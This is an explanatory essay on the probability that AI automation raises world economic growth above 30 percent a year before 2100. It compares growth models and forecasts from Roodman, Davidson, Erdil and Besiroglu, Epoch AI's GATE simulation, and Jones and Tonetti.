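# The probability that AI automation drives economic growth of 30 percent a year or more this century

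## What 30 percent growth means and how the question arose

The world economy has grown by a little over 3 percent a year for the past half century. Some economists and AI researchers think that artificial intelligence could raise that rate about tenfold before 2100, an acceleration on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Their argument begins with full automation, meaning that AI and robots can do all or nearly all economically valuable tasks at a cost no higher than human labor. Businesses could then add workers the way they now add machines, by buying more of them. Many other economists expect AI to raise growth by far less, including some who think AI will become extremely capable.

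### The threshold

Gross world product (GWP) is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, call growth explosive when GWP in some year exceeds 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing with the earlier peak instead of the previous year excludes recoveries from a collapse. Suppose a catastrophe cuts world output from 100 to 60, and rebuilding lifts it to 84 the next year. Output has grown by 40 percent, but that year does not count as explosive because output is still below its earlier peak, and no year will count until output passes 130.

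Ordinary growth is far below 30 percent a year. In July 2026, the International Monetary Fund forecast that world output would grow by 3.0 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027 (reported in Australian Industry Group 2026). Output doubles in about 23 years at 3 percent annual growth and in about 2.6 years at 30 percent. After a decade, the world economy would be about a third larger at the lower rate and about 14 times as large at the higher one.

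Growth rates are hard to judge intuitively, so the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend first estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years, then calculating the growth rate that implies. Becoming twice as rich in that time requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6 percent. Growth of 30 percent a year would make the world about 51 times as rich after 15 years.

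However, the definition requires only one year of such growth before 2100, not 15. This makes explosive growth easier to reach than the figure of 51 suggests, and it creates some odd borderline cases. An economy that grew 25 percent a year for two decades would end up 87 times larger without qualifying, while one that grew 31 percent in a single year and then stopped growing would qualify.

### The long record

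The world economy has never grown by 30 percent in a year. The table gives average growth rates calculated from the series in Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, which combines estimates of population and income per person.

| Period | World output, start to end (billions of 1990 dollars) | Average growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
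| 10,000 BCE–1 CE | 1.6 to 78 | 0.04% | 1,800 years |
| 1–1500 | 78 to 274 | 0.08% | 830 years |
| 1500–1820 | 274 to 741 | 0.3% | 220 years |
| 1820–1913 | 741 to 2,767 | 1.4% | 49 years |
| 1913–1950 | 2,767 to 5,318 | 1.8% | 39 years |
| 1950–1973 | 5,318 to 16,009 | 4.9% | 14 years |
| 1973–2019 | 16,009 to 73,640 | 3.4% | 21 years |

The fastest single year since 1950 was 1964, at 7.3 percent, about a quarter of the threshold.

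The evidence for the early rows is thin. The figure for 10,000 BCE is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. Roodman (2020) explains in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that most people lived barely above subsistence until 1800, so estimating ancient output mainly means estimating ancient population. Roodman adopts error margins ranging from 1 percent for the year 2000 to 75 percent for 1 CE and 100 percent for 10,000 BCE.

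Taken at face value, the series shows growth speeding up for thousands of years and then leveling off. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, dates the first growth above 0.03 percent a year to about 5000 BCE, above 0.3 percent to about 1400, and above 3 percent to shortly after 1900, though in Roodman's published table average growth between observations stays below 3 percent until after 1950. The first tenfold rise took millennia and the second took centuries, so a naive extrapolation puts the next one, to 30 percent, within decades. But in the richest economies, output per person has grown steadily at about 2 percent a year for 150 years.

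In a simple model of steady acceleration, the growth rate equals *s* × *Y*^*B*, where *Y* is the size of the economy and *s* is a constant. Growth is exponential, at a constant rate, if *B* is zero, and it speeds up as the economy gets larger if *B* is positive. Roodman's preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. Any positive value also implies that output becomes infinite at a finite date, and Roodman's median date is 2047. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, with some irony, extrapolated world population in the same way and projected that it would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by the time Roodman wrote. Roodman reads the 2047 result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly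 even growth suggest, and does not expect output to become infinite.

Researchers disagree about whether early growth followed such a curve. Michael Kremer's 1993 paper on population and technology made the classic case that it did, and explained the pattern by a loop in which more people have more ideas and better ideas feed more people. Kremer also compared five regions that had developed in isolation. Davidson reports that their levels of technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their populations in 10,000 BCE. But five regions are a small sample, and some began with better plants and animals to domesticate.

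Ben Garfinkel (2020) re-examined the data in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and found very little support for a long-standing acceleration in growth. Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE appear to derive from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but a one-off transition explains that rise at least as well as a long-standing acceleration does. In a long reply beneath the essay, a commenter concedes that the early data are weak, since an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of 1 CE could erase the apparent speed-up between the ancient and medieval periods. The commenter adds that the reliable data begin around 1500, and that growth has since climbed for centuries, which is hard to fit with a few separate eras of constant growth.

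Roodman's own tests partly support both sides. When he fitted his model only to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, so the Industrial Revolution was a sharper break than the smooth curve predicts. Growth in recent decades has been slower than the curve predicts. The acceleration after 1500 is well established, but the pattern before it is mostly unknown. If past growth rose in a series of steps, another step is possible, but the historical record gives no indication of when it would happen. A forecast for this century therefore needs a reason to expect AI to cause one.

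### The economic terms

The proposed reasons rely on a few concepts that a bakery can illustrate. A bakery produces bread using ovens, bakers, floor space and recipes. An input is accumulable if reinvesting output brings more of it. Ovens are accumulable because the owner can use money from selling bread to buy another one. Bakers are not accumulable, at least for an economy as a whole, because in rich countries higher incomes have gone with smaller families since about 1880, and extra output no longer brings extra workers. Under full automation, extra output would again bring extra workers, in the form of computers and robots.

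Returns to scale describe how much output rises when all inputs double. Opening a second bakery with the same staff and equipment as the first doubles the bread, so returns are constant. The second bakery doesn't need its own recipes, because both can use the same ones at once. If the recipes also become twice as good, output quadruples. Returns are therefore increasing when ideas count as inputs, because doubling every input more than doubles output. But if a bakery buys ovens without hiring bakers, each new oven adds less bread than the last.

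Growth accelerates when the accumulable inputs together have increasing returns. If output is *Y* = *K*^*α*, where *K* stands for all accumulable inputs, and people reinvest a fixed share *s* of output, then *K* grows at the rate *s* × *K*^(*α*−1), ignoring wear and tear. This rate is constant when *α* is 1. When *α* is 0.4, a tenfold increase in *K* cuts the growth rate to a quarter of its previous level. When *α* is 1.1, the same increase raises the growth rate by 26 percent, and the rate keeps rising as *K* grows.

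Economists measure the contribution of technology and ideas as total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined inputs. If a bakery changes its method and makes 5 percent more bread with the same bakers and ovens, its TFP has risen by 5 percent. Returns to research are the percentage by which productivity eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent and stays there. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for the United States, which implies that permanently doubling research effort would eventually raise productivity by about a quarter.

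The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input or task can replace another. Suppose that selling bread takes baking, *b*, and delivery, *d*, in equal measure. With an elasticity of 0.5, output is 2/(1/*b* + 1/*d*), which equals 1 when both tasks stand at 1. If machines raise baking tenfold, output rises to 1.8, but if they raise it a thousandfold, output still falls just short of 2. Delivery is now a bottleneck task, or weak link, because nobody has automated it and its slow growth limits total output. With an elasticity of 2, a hundredfold rise in baking would lift output thirtyfold, and there would be no ceiling. The ceiling exists only when the elasticity is below one. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for capital and labor in the United States, though the figure for individual tasks in a heavily automated economy could differ.

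The doubling of output in the first bakery is a level effect, a one-time rise. A growth effect would raise the rate of growth in every later year. The distinction matters less for the 30 percent threshold than in most of economics, because a level effect can exceed the threshold if it happens quickly enough. Output that doubles over two years grows 41 percent a year, while output that doubles over twenty years grows 3.5 percent a year.

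Some published probabilities are conditional on full automation becoming possible this century, while others are overall probabilities that also account for the chance that it doesn't. Someone who gives full automation a 60 percent chance, and explosive growth a 50 percent chance if it becomes possible, would put the overall probability at 30 percent, plus a little for explosive growth without full automation. The conditional probability is below 100 percent mainly because there may be a blocker, an obstacle that would by itself prevent explosive growth even if AI could do nearly all tasks.

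### From Hanson to the present debate

Economists have written about machines that replace workers since David Ricardo in 1821. In 2001, Robin Hanson asked in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* what would happen to growth if machines could replace nearly all workers. In Hanson's simplest model, labor is the sum of human and machine workers, and the price of computers halves every two years. While computers cost too much to replace people, world output grows by 4.3 percent a year and doubles every 16 years. Once they are cheap enough, the number of machine workers can grow as fast as demand for them, and output doubles every 18 months. If some jobs remain exclusively human, output doubles every 27 months in Hanson's example, which is still growth of about 36 percent a year. These results depend heavily on the falling price of computers, which the model takes as given.

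Aghion, Jones and Jones later modeled AI as the latest stage of a long process of automation. They argued that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve", so automating most tasks could leave the growth rate close to where it was.

Davidson's study arose because Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, wanted to know how soon AI might transform the economy. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated a chance of about 80 percent that AI that drives growth of 20 to 30 percent a year would exist by 2100. Davidson asked whether economics gave strong grounds for dismissing such a high figure, and concluded that it did not, while judging explosive growth "plausible but far from certain".

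Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, reviewed the arguments on both sides in 2023 and revised their paper in 2024. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They give Davidson's figure as 30 percent, but that figure assumes sufficiently advanced AI, so his estimate without that condition would be lower and further from theirs.

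The debate has since settled into three broad positions. Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not. Moll and Imas take a middle position. For the next 10 to 15 years, they consider 4 to 5 percent a year a reasonable baseline for advanced economies and rates above 10 percent extremely unlikely, but they make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Other economists expect AI to add only modestly to growth, as one useful technology among many.

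## The case that explosive growth is about as likely as not

The case for even odds starts with labor, the most important input to production and the only major one that reinvestment can't expand. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI able to do people's work would let reinvestment expand labor too. They draw two main arguments from this, one about research and one about the price of an AI worker. A third argument is that automating most tasks within a decade or so would cause a one-time rise in output, with growth above 30 percent a year while it lasted, even if people kept some of the work.

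### How reinvestment could make growth accelerate

Output is *Y* = *A* × *F*(inputs), where *A* is productivity and *F* is what workers, machines and buildings produce together at a given level of technology. The effect of reinvestment on growth depends on returns to research, *r*, and returns to scale on the accumulable inputs alone, *d*. Here *d* is the percentage by which *F* rises when every accumulable input rises by 1 percent. Suppose output rises by 1 percent and people keep spending the same shares of it on research and new equipment.

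1. Research effort rises by 1 percent, which eventually raises *A* by *r* percent.
2. Spending on accumulable inputs also rises by 1 percent. Once their stocks have caught up, *F* is *d* percent higher.
3. Output is *A* times *F*, so the first 1 percent has brought a further rise of about *r* + *d* percent.

If *r* + *d* is less than 1, each round of reinvestment adds less than the round before, and growth fades unless something outside the loop sustains it. If the sum is 1, growth is steady. If it is more than 1, each round adds more than the last and growth accelerates.

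The equations give the same answer. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that *A* grows at a rate proportional to *A*^(−*φ*) × *R*^*λ*, where *R* is research effort, *λ* measures how much extra effort speeds up progress at the time, and *φ* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. For *A* to grow steadily, *R*^*λ* has to grow as fast as *A*^*φ*, so *A* grows *r* = *λ*/*φ* times as fast as *R*. If research effort and accumulable inputs grow with output at a rate *g*, then *g* = *rg* + *dg*, so growth can be steady only if *r* + *d* = 1.

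In today's economy the sum is well below 1. Machines and buildings have a weight of about 0.3 in production and labor about 0.7, so with *r* at 0.32 the sum is 0.62. With these numbers, output grows about 1.8 times as fast as the population in the long run, and it stops growing if the population does.

Full automation would raise *d* to about 1, and the sum to about 1.32, because people could then copy workers along with buildings and equipment. But growth would accelerate as long as *d* exceeded 0.68, so inputs that nobody can expand, such as land, could have nearly a third of the weight in production without preventing acceleration.

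This argument depends on the theory that people produce ideas and ideas produce growth. Erdil and Besiroglu say the theory explains why economic growth sped up while food supplies limited population, why it stopped speeding up when population growth slowed in the 20th century, and why over long periods it has stayed close to the rates at which populations can grow.

Davidson favors the theory for a different reason. Most models that produce constant growth do so only if some parameter has one exact value, such as *r* + *d* = 1, and they rarely explain why it should. Steady growth in the population, and so in the number of researchers, is a more natural explanation for the past century's steady economic growth. Davidson thinks this explanation is about 75 percent likely to be right. The main rival explanation is that institutions such as property rights are the deeper cause of growth, in which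 case multiplying the workforce might achieve much less. Erdil and Besiroglu give this possibility some weight.

A sum above 1 does not guarantee 30 percent growth by 2100. In Erdil and Besiroglu's equations, the growth rate on the accelerating path is proportional to *Y*^*b*, where *b* = (*r* + *d* − 1)/(1/*φ* + *d*). If *d* is 1 and *λ* is 1, meaning that doubling research effort immediately doubles the pace of progress, *b* is about 0.24. That is less than half of Roodman's historical estimate of 0.55, and it means each doubling of output raises the growth rate by only 18 percent. An economy that started at 3 percent growth would have to grow about 13,000-fold to reach 30 percent, which would take more than 120 years. One that started at 10 percent would have to grow about 90-fold, which would take under 30 years.

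So the chance of reaching 30 percent growth depends heavily on how fast the economy is growing soon after AI becomes able to replace workers. Increasing returns can raise growth from 10 percent to 30 percent within this century, but they are too weak to raise it from 3 percent to 30 percent in that time. Something else has to raise growth to about 10 percent first, and the obvious candidate is the rapid production of AI workers.

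"Research effort" in this argument covers more than laboratories. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil and Besiroglu said that inventions and the industries around them develop together. Edison tested many filaments to find one that worked, but hardly anyone could use a light bulb until he had also built power plants and run lines to people's homes. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore doubt that AI researchers could cause an economic explosion just by improving their own software. They expect something more like the Industrial Revolution, with many industries growing and improving at once.

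### The price of a digital worker

The second argument does not require any new technology once AI can do people's jobs. Productivity (*A*) stays fixed, and returns to scale are constant. Output is *Y* = *A* × *L*^0.7 × *K*^0.3, where *L* is the total number of human and AI workers and *K* is other capital. Anyone can buy another AI worker for *c* dollars, and people save and invest a share *s* of output.

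Under these assumptions growth settles at a constant rate, which is highest when 70 percent of investment goes to AI workers and 30 percent to other capital. If wear and tear is ignored, that rate is 0.54 × *A* × *s* / *c*^0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate *A* from the American economy of 2019, in which 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital produced about $20 trillion of output. The growth rate then comes to roughly 1,262 × *s* / *c*^0.7. It reaches 0.3, or 30 percent a year, if

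*c* ≤ *s*^(10/7) × $150,000.

They put the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000, so a savings rate of 20 percent, which is ordinary for a Western country, is enough. They estimate this cost by comparing a computer chip with a brain. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip when they wrote, cost about $30,000 and could in practice perform about 1.6 × 10^15 operations a second. Joseph Carlsmith's best guess for the human brain is 10^15. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, one chip could do the work of 1.6 people.

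However, the formula uses the up-front cost of a worker who lasts for several years, and the $15,000 is the cost of one worker for one year. Erdil and Besiroglu get it by spreading the price of a chip and its electricity over three years of use. From the same inputs, the up-front cost is about $19,000 for the chip alone, or $37,500 if three years of electricity counts as part of the purchase.

| Cost per AI worker | Growth per year if people save 20% | Savings rate needed for 30% growth |
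|---|---|---|
| $15,000 (the original figure) | 30% | 20% |
| $19,000 (chip only) | 26% | 23% |
| $37,500 (chip and electricity) | 16% | 38% |
| $150,000 (ten times the original figure) | 6% | 100% |

Depreciation raises the required saving rate further. If chips last three years, a third of the AI workforce needs replacing every year, and even at the chip-only price people would have to save about 41 percent of output. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that heavy depreciation would double their figure to 40 percent, but point out that some East Asian countries have saved that much. They add that AI could raise saving by making investment more profitable, or lower it if people spend more now because they expect to be richer later.

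All these figures are in 2023 prices. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a trend in which the cost of computation halves every 2.5 years. If that trend has held, the extrapolated chip-only price in late 2026 is about $8,000, and the savings rate needed, including wear, is about 23 percent. The calculation doesn't account for a rush to build AI workers, which could drive up the price of chips.

The amount of computation needed to match a human worker is more uncertain than the price of computing. Carlsmith's higher estimate for the brain is 10^16 operations a second, which would make each AI worker ten times as expensive. At a 20 percent savings rate, growth in the formula would then be 6 percent a year, twice the present rate but far from explosive. AI software could also be much less or much more efficient than the brain.

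Still, the same price trend would make up for a tenfold error in about eight years. The calculation is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if AI could replace workers today, but better evidence about what would happen in 2050, provided computing keeps getting cheaper.

Robots are a harder problem for the argument. The calculation includes only the cost of computing, but many jobs require a body, and Erdil and Besiroglu cite a cost of around $100,000 for a spot-welding industrial robot. If every AI worker needed one, the cost per worker would rise to about $119,000 and people would have to save 85 percent of output. Many AI workers would need no robot, and robots should get cheaper as factories make more of them, but nobody knows by how much. Erdil and Besiroglu list the cost of capable robots among the open questions that could change their minds.

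Besiroglu gave a quicker version of the argument in the interview with Patel. A $30,000 chip that can do the work of a person would earn $50,000 to $100,000 a year at American wages, so it would pay for itself in well under a year, and the economy might double about once a year. This growth is faster than the formula predicts because the estimate assumes wages stay at today's level. As AI workers multiply, each has less equipment and space to work with and adds less to output. In the model, the value of one worker's labor falls from about $78,000 a year to about $23,000, and the doubling time lengthens to more than two years.

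Delays in investment would slow growth further. In an appendix, Erdil and Besiroglu suppose that investment takes time to respond to higher savings. A lag of about three years cuts the growth rate by roughly 40 percent. As they say, this effect is small beside the other uncertainties, but it would reduce growth of 30 percent to 19 percent.

It is also unclear who would buy all this output. If the human population doubled, output might double without anyone getting richer. With AI workers, the number of human consumers stays about the same, so each of them has to consume far more. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that this would make explosive growth much harder if AI did little to speed up research. They reply that bringing everyone up to the living standards of their country's richest people would multiply output many times without any new technology. That is probably enough to answer the objection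 for a single year of growth above 30 percent, but it is a weaker answer for decades of such growth.

### Davidson's estimate

Davidson reached a similar view of the economics in 2021 and explained step by step how he turned it into a probability. He starts with the chance that AI will be able to do any remote job as well as a top professional by 2080, which he calls a "virtual worker". He chose 2080 rather than 2100 because in some of the models growth takes a few decades to reach 30 percent after AI can replace people.

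Davidson estimates that chance by taking a weighted average of three sources. He adjusts Cotra's forecast, which is based on the computing power that such AI would require, down to 50 percent and gives it a weight of 0.7. He gives weights of 0.15 each to a survey of AI researchers, which he reads as implying 45 percent, and to his own estimate of 15 percent from historical analogies. The result is about 45 percent.

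Next he asks whether such AI would tend to cause explosive growth. He gives 80 percent weight to theories in which ideas drive growth, which generally imply that it would. He raises this to 90 percent because many other theories agree, then lowers it to 80 percent because all of them might fail in an economy so unlike today's. He also allows a 25 percent chance that an unforeseen bottleneck prevents explosive growth, though he says he did very little research on this. Multiplying 80 percent by 75 percent gives a 60 percent probability of explosive growth if the AI arrives in time.

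Multiplying 45 percent by 60 percent gives 27 percent. Davidson adds a 2 percent chance of explosive growth without such AI and rounds the total to 30 percent. He says that on another day he might have said 15 percent or 60 percent. In his main text he commits only to a probability above 10 percent.

Erdil and Besiroglu misreport this 30 percent probability as conditional on advanced AI. It is Davidson's overall estimate, and his estimate conditional on advanced AI is 60 percent. His definition of explosive growth is also stricter than theirs. In the appendix that gives these numbers, he defines it as more than ten years in which output *per person* grows by over 30 percent a year, so his probability of a single year above 30 percent would presumably be higher.

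Davidson was therefore no more skeptical than Erdil and Besiroglu about what AI would do to the economy. His overall figure is lower than theirs mainly because in 2021 he thought it slightly more likely than not that the AI would arrive too late. Someone who accepted the rest of his reasoning but gave a 90 percent chance of a virtual worker by 2080 would put the overall probability at 54 percent. His weakest estimate is the 25 percent for bottlenecks, which most of the later debate has been about.

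### Epoch AI's simulation

Erdil and Besiroglu's calculations describe an economy in which AI can already do everything. In March 2025 their organization, Epoch AI, released a model of the transition to that point, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE). The model, described in *GATE* (2025), has three linked parts. Investment buys computing power and pays for research into better chips and algorithms. Some of the computing power goes to training AI, and more training lets AI do a larger share of tasks. The rest runs digital workers, who produce output alongside people, machines and natural resources. Part of that output is then reinvested in AI.

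The technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), sets out the model's assumptions. An imaginary planner with perfect foresight chooses how much to invest each year to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. Production has constant returns to scale, and technology outside AI does not improve. GATE's economics are therefore closer to the argument about cheap digital workers than to the one about increasing returns, except that research makes the digital workers cheaper over time. The model includes some sources of delay, such as the extra cost of building computing capacity quickly. But it also assumes that enough computing power will eventually automate any task, and that AI can replace people in physical jobs without robots.

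Epoch AI reported that automation in its model raised growth to 2 to 20 times its usual 3 percent a year, or 6 to 60 percent. Three months later, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reported that, with the model's default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, and passes 30 percent when AI can do 50 to 70 percent of them. These settings include a fairly strong bottleneck effect, equivalent to an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6.

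Potlogea and Ho then added three pessimistic assumptions to the model: AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt whether full automation is possible, and people who lose work to AI never move to other tasks. With these assumptions, growth was 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it still became explosive at around full automation. They had expected bottlenecks to matter more, and concluded that explosive growth was possible in a wider range of circumstances than they had thought.

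The results for investment are much harder to believe. In the simulation, the best level of world investment in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Stargate, a data-center plan by OpenAI and its partners, was among the largest commitments of the time at $500 billion. Epoch AI had described investing 10 percent of world output in computing as about a 50-fold increase, which implies that actual investment was near 0.2 percent, or roughly $200 billion a year.

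The planner invests so much because the reward is large. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI produce much of that value, so achieving it even a few years sooner is worth trillions. Potlogea and Ho considered why real investors don't invest this much. Adding uncertainty and research benefits that investors don't capture to the model lowered the initial investment only from 24 percent of world output to 15 percent. They also mention fear of future regulation or taxes, the unknown cost of robots, and the possibility that GATE is wrong in ways that investors can see. They could not identify the main cause, but took the result as some evidence that the world was investing too little.

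The gap between the investment in GATE and actual investment is at least as much evidence against the model as for it. A planner who knew that full automation was coming, and roughly what it would cost, would invest enormous sums, but both the prospect and the cost are in dispute. GATE's dates are also unreliable. Its default settings produce growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves called extremely unlikely, and that path begins with trillions of dollars of investment that nobody made. GATE's more useful finding is that growth can rise sharply well before AI can do everything, provided that digital workers are cheap and need no bodies.

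Some AI researchers, by contrast, consider GATE too cautious because it leaves out technical progress in the rest of the economy and the possibility that AI could improve its own software very quickly. Potlogea and Ho recommend optimism with moderate confidence. They think anyone who puts the chance of 30 percent growth this century below 1 percent or above 99 percent is probably misjudging it.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's verdict

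Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth at "about even" because nearly every standard growth model produces it once AI can cheaply replace people in most or all tasks, and few of the objections come with numbers showing that they would prevent it. They caution against confidence because several objections are credible, even if none is decisive, and the models have never been tested on an economy like the one they are being used to predict.

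The paper uses nearly the same words for two different probabilities, so its verdict is less precise than it sounds. The introduction gives even odds that automation and explosive growth will both happen. The discussion near the end says that if AI can do nearly all tasks, explosive growth is "about as likely as not," which it defines as a probability of 33 to 66 percent. It adds that anything below 20 percent would be unreasonably low. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the paper, describes the overall odds as both "about even" and "slightly better than even."

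The overall and conditional probabilities can both be close to 50 percent only if full automation this century is close to certain. Even with a conditional probability of 66 percent, the top of its range, an overall probability of 50 percent would require a 76 percent chance of full automation. Erdil and Besiroglu argue only for the conditional probability. They say they find the overall figure plausible, but refer readers to other work for the reasons.

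Erdil and Besiroglu have since left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they now have a financial interest in the subject. In the 2025 interview with Patel, Besiroglu sounded more confident than he had in the paper. He thought explosive growth would follow once AI could flexibly substitute for people. Erdil named regulation as the strongest objection, and did not think it unreasonable to give a 10 to 20 percent chance that worldwide restrictions would keep growth below the threshold. Neither gave a new overall probability.

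They did not expect any of this soon. Erdil expected AI that could do everything a remote worker does around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it somewhat earlier. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil gave such AI about a 30 percent chance of arriving within ten years. Since he thinks explosive growth depends on automation at least this broad, he evidently does not expect 30 percent growth within a decade either. But AI that arrived in 2045 would still leave 55 years of the century, enough time for increasing returns to raise growth from 10 percent to 30 percent.

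## The case for faster growth that stays well below 30 percent

Some economists expect AI to become extremely capable but think growth will stay in single digits for decades, or reach the teens at most. Few deny that growth could explode if machines did everything, but they argue that the last human tasks will take a long time to automate and will limit growth until then. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, have developed this argument in detail, starting with how automation raised growth in the past.

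### What automation has done for growth so far

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats the economy as a large set of tasks that either people or machines can do. Businesses automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than people. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is only 0.3, so any task that improves slowly is a bottleneck.

In this model, switching to a machine does not itself raise productivity. Suppose a bakery pays $10 in wages to have a batch of dough kneaded, while kneading machines get cheaper every year. The owner buys a machine when its cost per batch falls to $10, so the bakery saves nothing at first. The savings come later, because machines improve faster than bakers do. If the difference is 3.6 percentage points a year, then after 20 years a machine kneads dough at about half the cost of a baker.

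Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines had a lead of at least this size in American private business between 1950 and 2023. About 35 percent of income went to machines and other capital, so the lead added about 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity. That accounts for all of the growth in total factor productivity, which averaged 1.2 percent a year. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while existing machines kept improving, at least 87 percent of that growth would not have happened.

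Computers show why businesses have to keep automating new tasks. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of business income has fallen from a peak of about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. As computing became abundant, the economy came to depend more on everything else, which is expected when the elasticity of substitution between computing and other inputs is below one.

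The weakest part of the study is its measure of how much businesses have automated. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and to estimate how much of each task machines did at different dates. The answers imply that machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, so they took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic". If the true rate was half as high, the minimum lead of machines over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the data no longer show that automation drove most of past growth.

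### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then use the model to simulate the future. In the model, people spend part of output on research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. The slow case assumes machines keep improving at the same rate as they have in American business as a whole, and the fast case assumes machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry.

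| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of machines over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Remaining human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | About 4% |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Growth explodes after about 2100 | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
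| If people keep 3% of tasks forever | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% |

In the slow case, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be if growth stayed constant. Whether machines will eventually do every task makes almost no difference over the next 75 years, so explosive growth does not arrive this century either way.

In the fast case, by contrast, growth passes 30 percent sometime between 2040 and 2060 unless some essential tasks stay human forever. Jones and Tonetti describe the two cases as extremes and expect reality to combine elements of both. Their work is therefore better evidence for a long delay before growth reaches 30 percent than for a ceiling below that rate.

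The cases differ so much because the feedback from output to research and investment is stronger in the fast one. Jones and Tonetti measure it with a number, *Φ*. In the long run, income per person grows *Φ* times as fast as total output, and total output grows at the rate of income per person plus the rate of population growth, *n*. Solving for the growth of income per person gives

*g* = *Φn* / (1 − *Φ*).

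This works only if *Φ* is below 1, because above 1 growth accelerates without limit. The fast case has a *Φ* of 2.06. The slow case has a *Φ* of 0.95. With population growth of 1 percent a year, that implies income per person will eventually grow by 19 percent a year, though the economy approaches that rate very slowly.

That 19 percent figure is unreliable. It would be 9 percent with a *Φ* of 0.90 and 32 percent with a *Φ* of 0.97. It also requires the population to keep growing by 1 percent a year, but population growth has been slowing since 1968.

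*Φ* depends on the elasticity between tasks, which is hard to measure. In a January 2026 version of the model, Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.3. *Φ* was then 1.40, so growth exploded in the slow case, but they calculated that income would take about 178 years to become infinite. Output in 2060 was 19 percent above trend, compared with 13 percent for income per person in the later version. The two versions therefore give similar results for the next few decades, even though they differ on whether growth ever explodes.

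For this century, the pace of automation matters more than the long-run formula. The number of tasks left to people halves every 41 years at the slow case's initial rate and every 17 years at the fast case's. The rate rises over time in both simulations, but in the slow case it starts too low to matter much before 2100. The fast case's dates are probably too early, because that simulation begins with growth at twice its usual rate. But AI could automate tasks faster than the computer industry has in the past. If AI learned most remaining jobs within a decade, the pace would be many times faster than in either case.

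### Why Jones expects a slow explosion

Jones (2026) draws on this model in a broader essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. He thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but he expects bottleneck tasks to delay the large gains until machines have taken over the vast majority of them. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

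Jones cites the steady American growth rate of about 2 percent a year as historical evidence. Electricity, engines, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in the past 150 years, and several of them automated parts of research, yet none raised the long-run rate. One explanation is that growth would have slowed without them. AI could likewise keep growth at 2 percent rather than raise it, although Jones calls this the pessimistic view.

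The record is good evidence that a technology won't make growth jump if it leaves people with essential work. It is weaker evidence about full automation, because none of those inventions came close to replacing all human labor. In Jones's own model, growth explodes when the last human tasks are automated.

How much AI could achieve before then depends on the elasticity. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay, reports one of Jones's illustrations. If AI replaced all cognitive labor, and that labor made up half of the economy's inputs, GDP would rise by only 19 percent. In a similar exercise, Jones and Tonetti suppose that machines become infinitely good at cognitive work worth a third of GDP. Output then rises by 18 percent with an elasticity of 0.3, by 50 percent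 with 0.5, and by 238 percent with 0.75. These calculations hold investment, research and everything else fixed, so they understate what AI would do over several decades.

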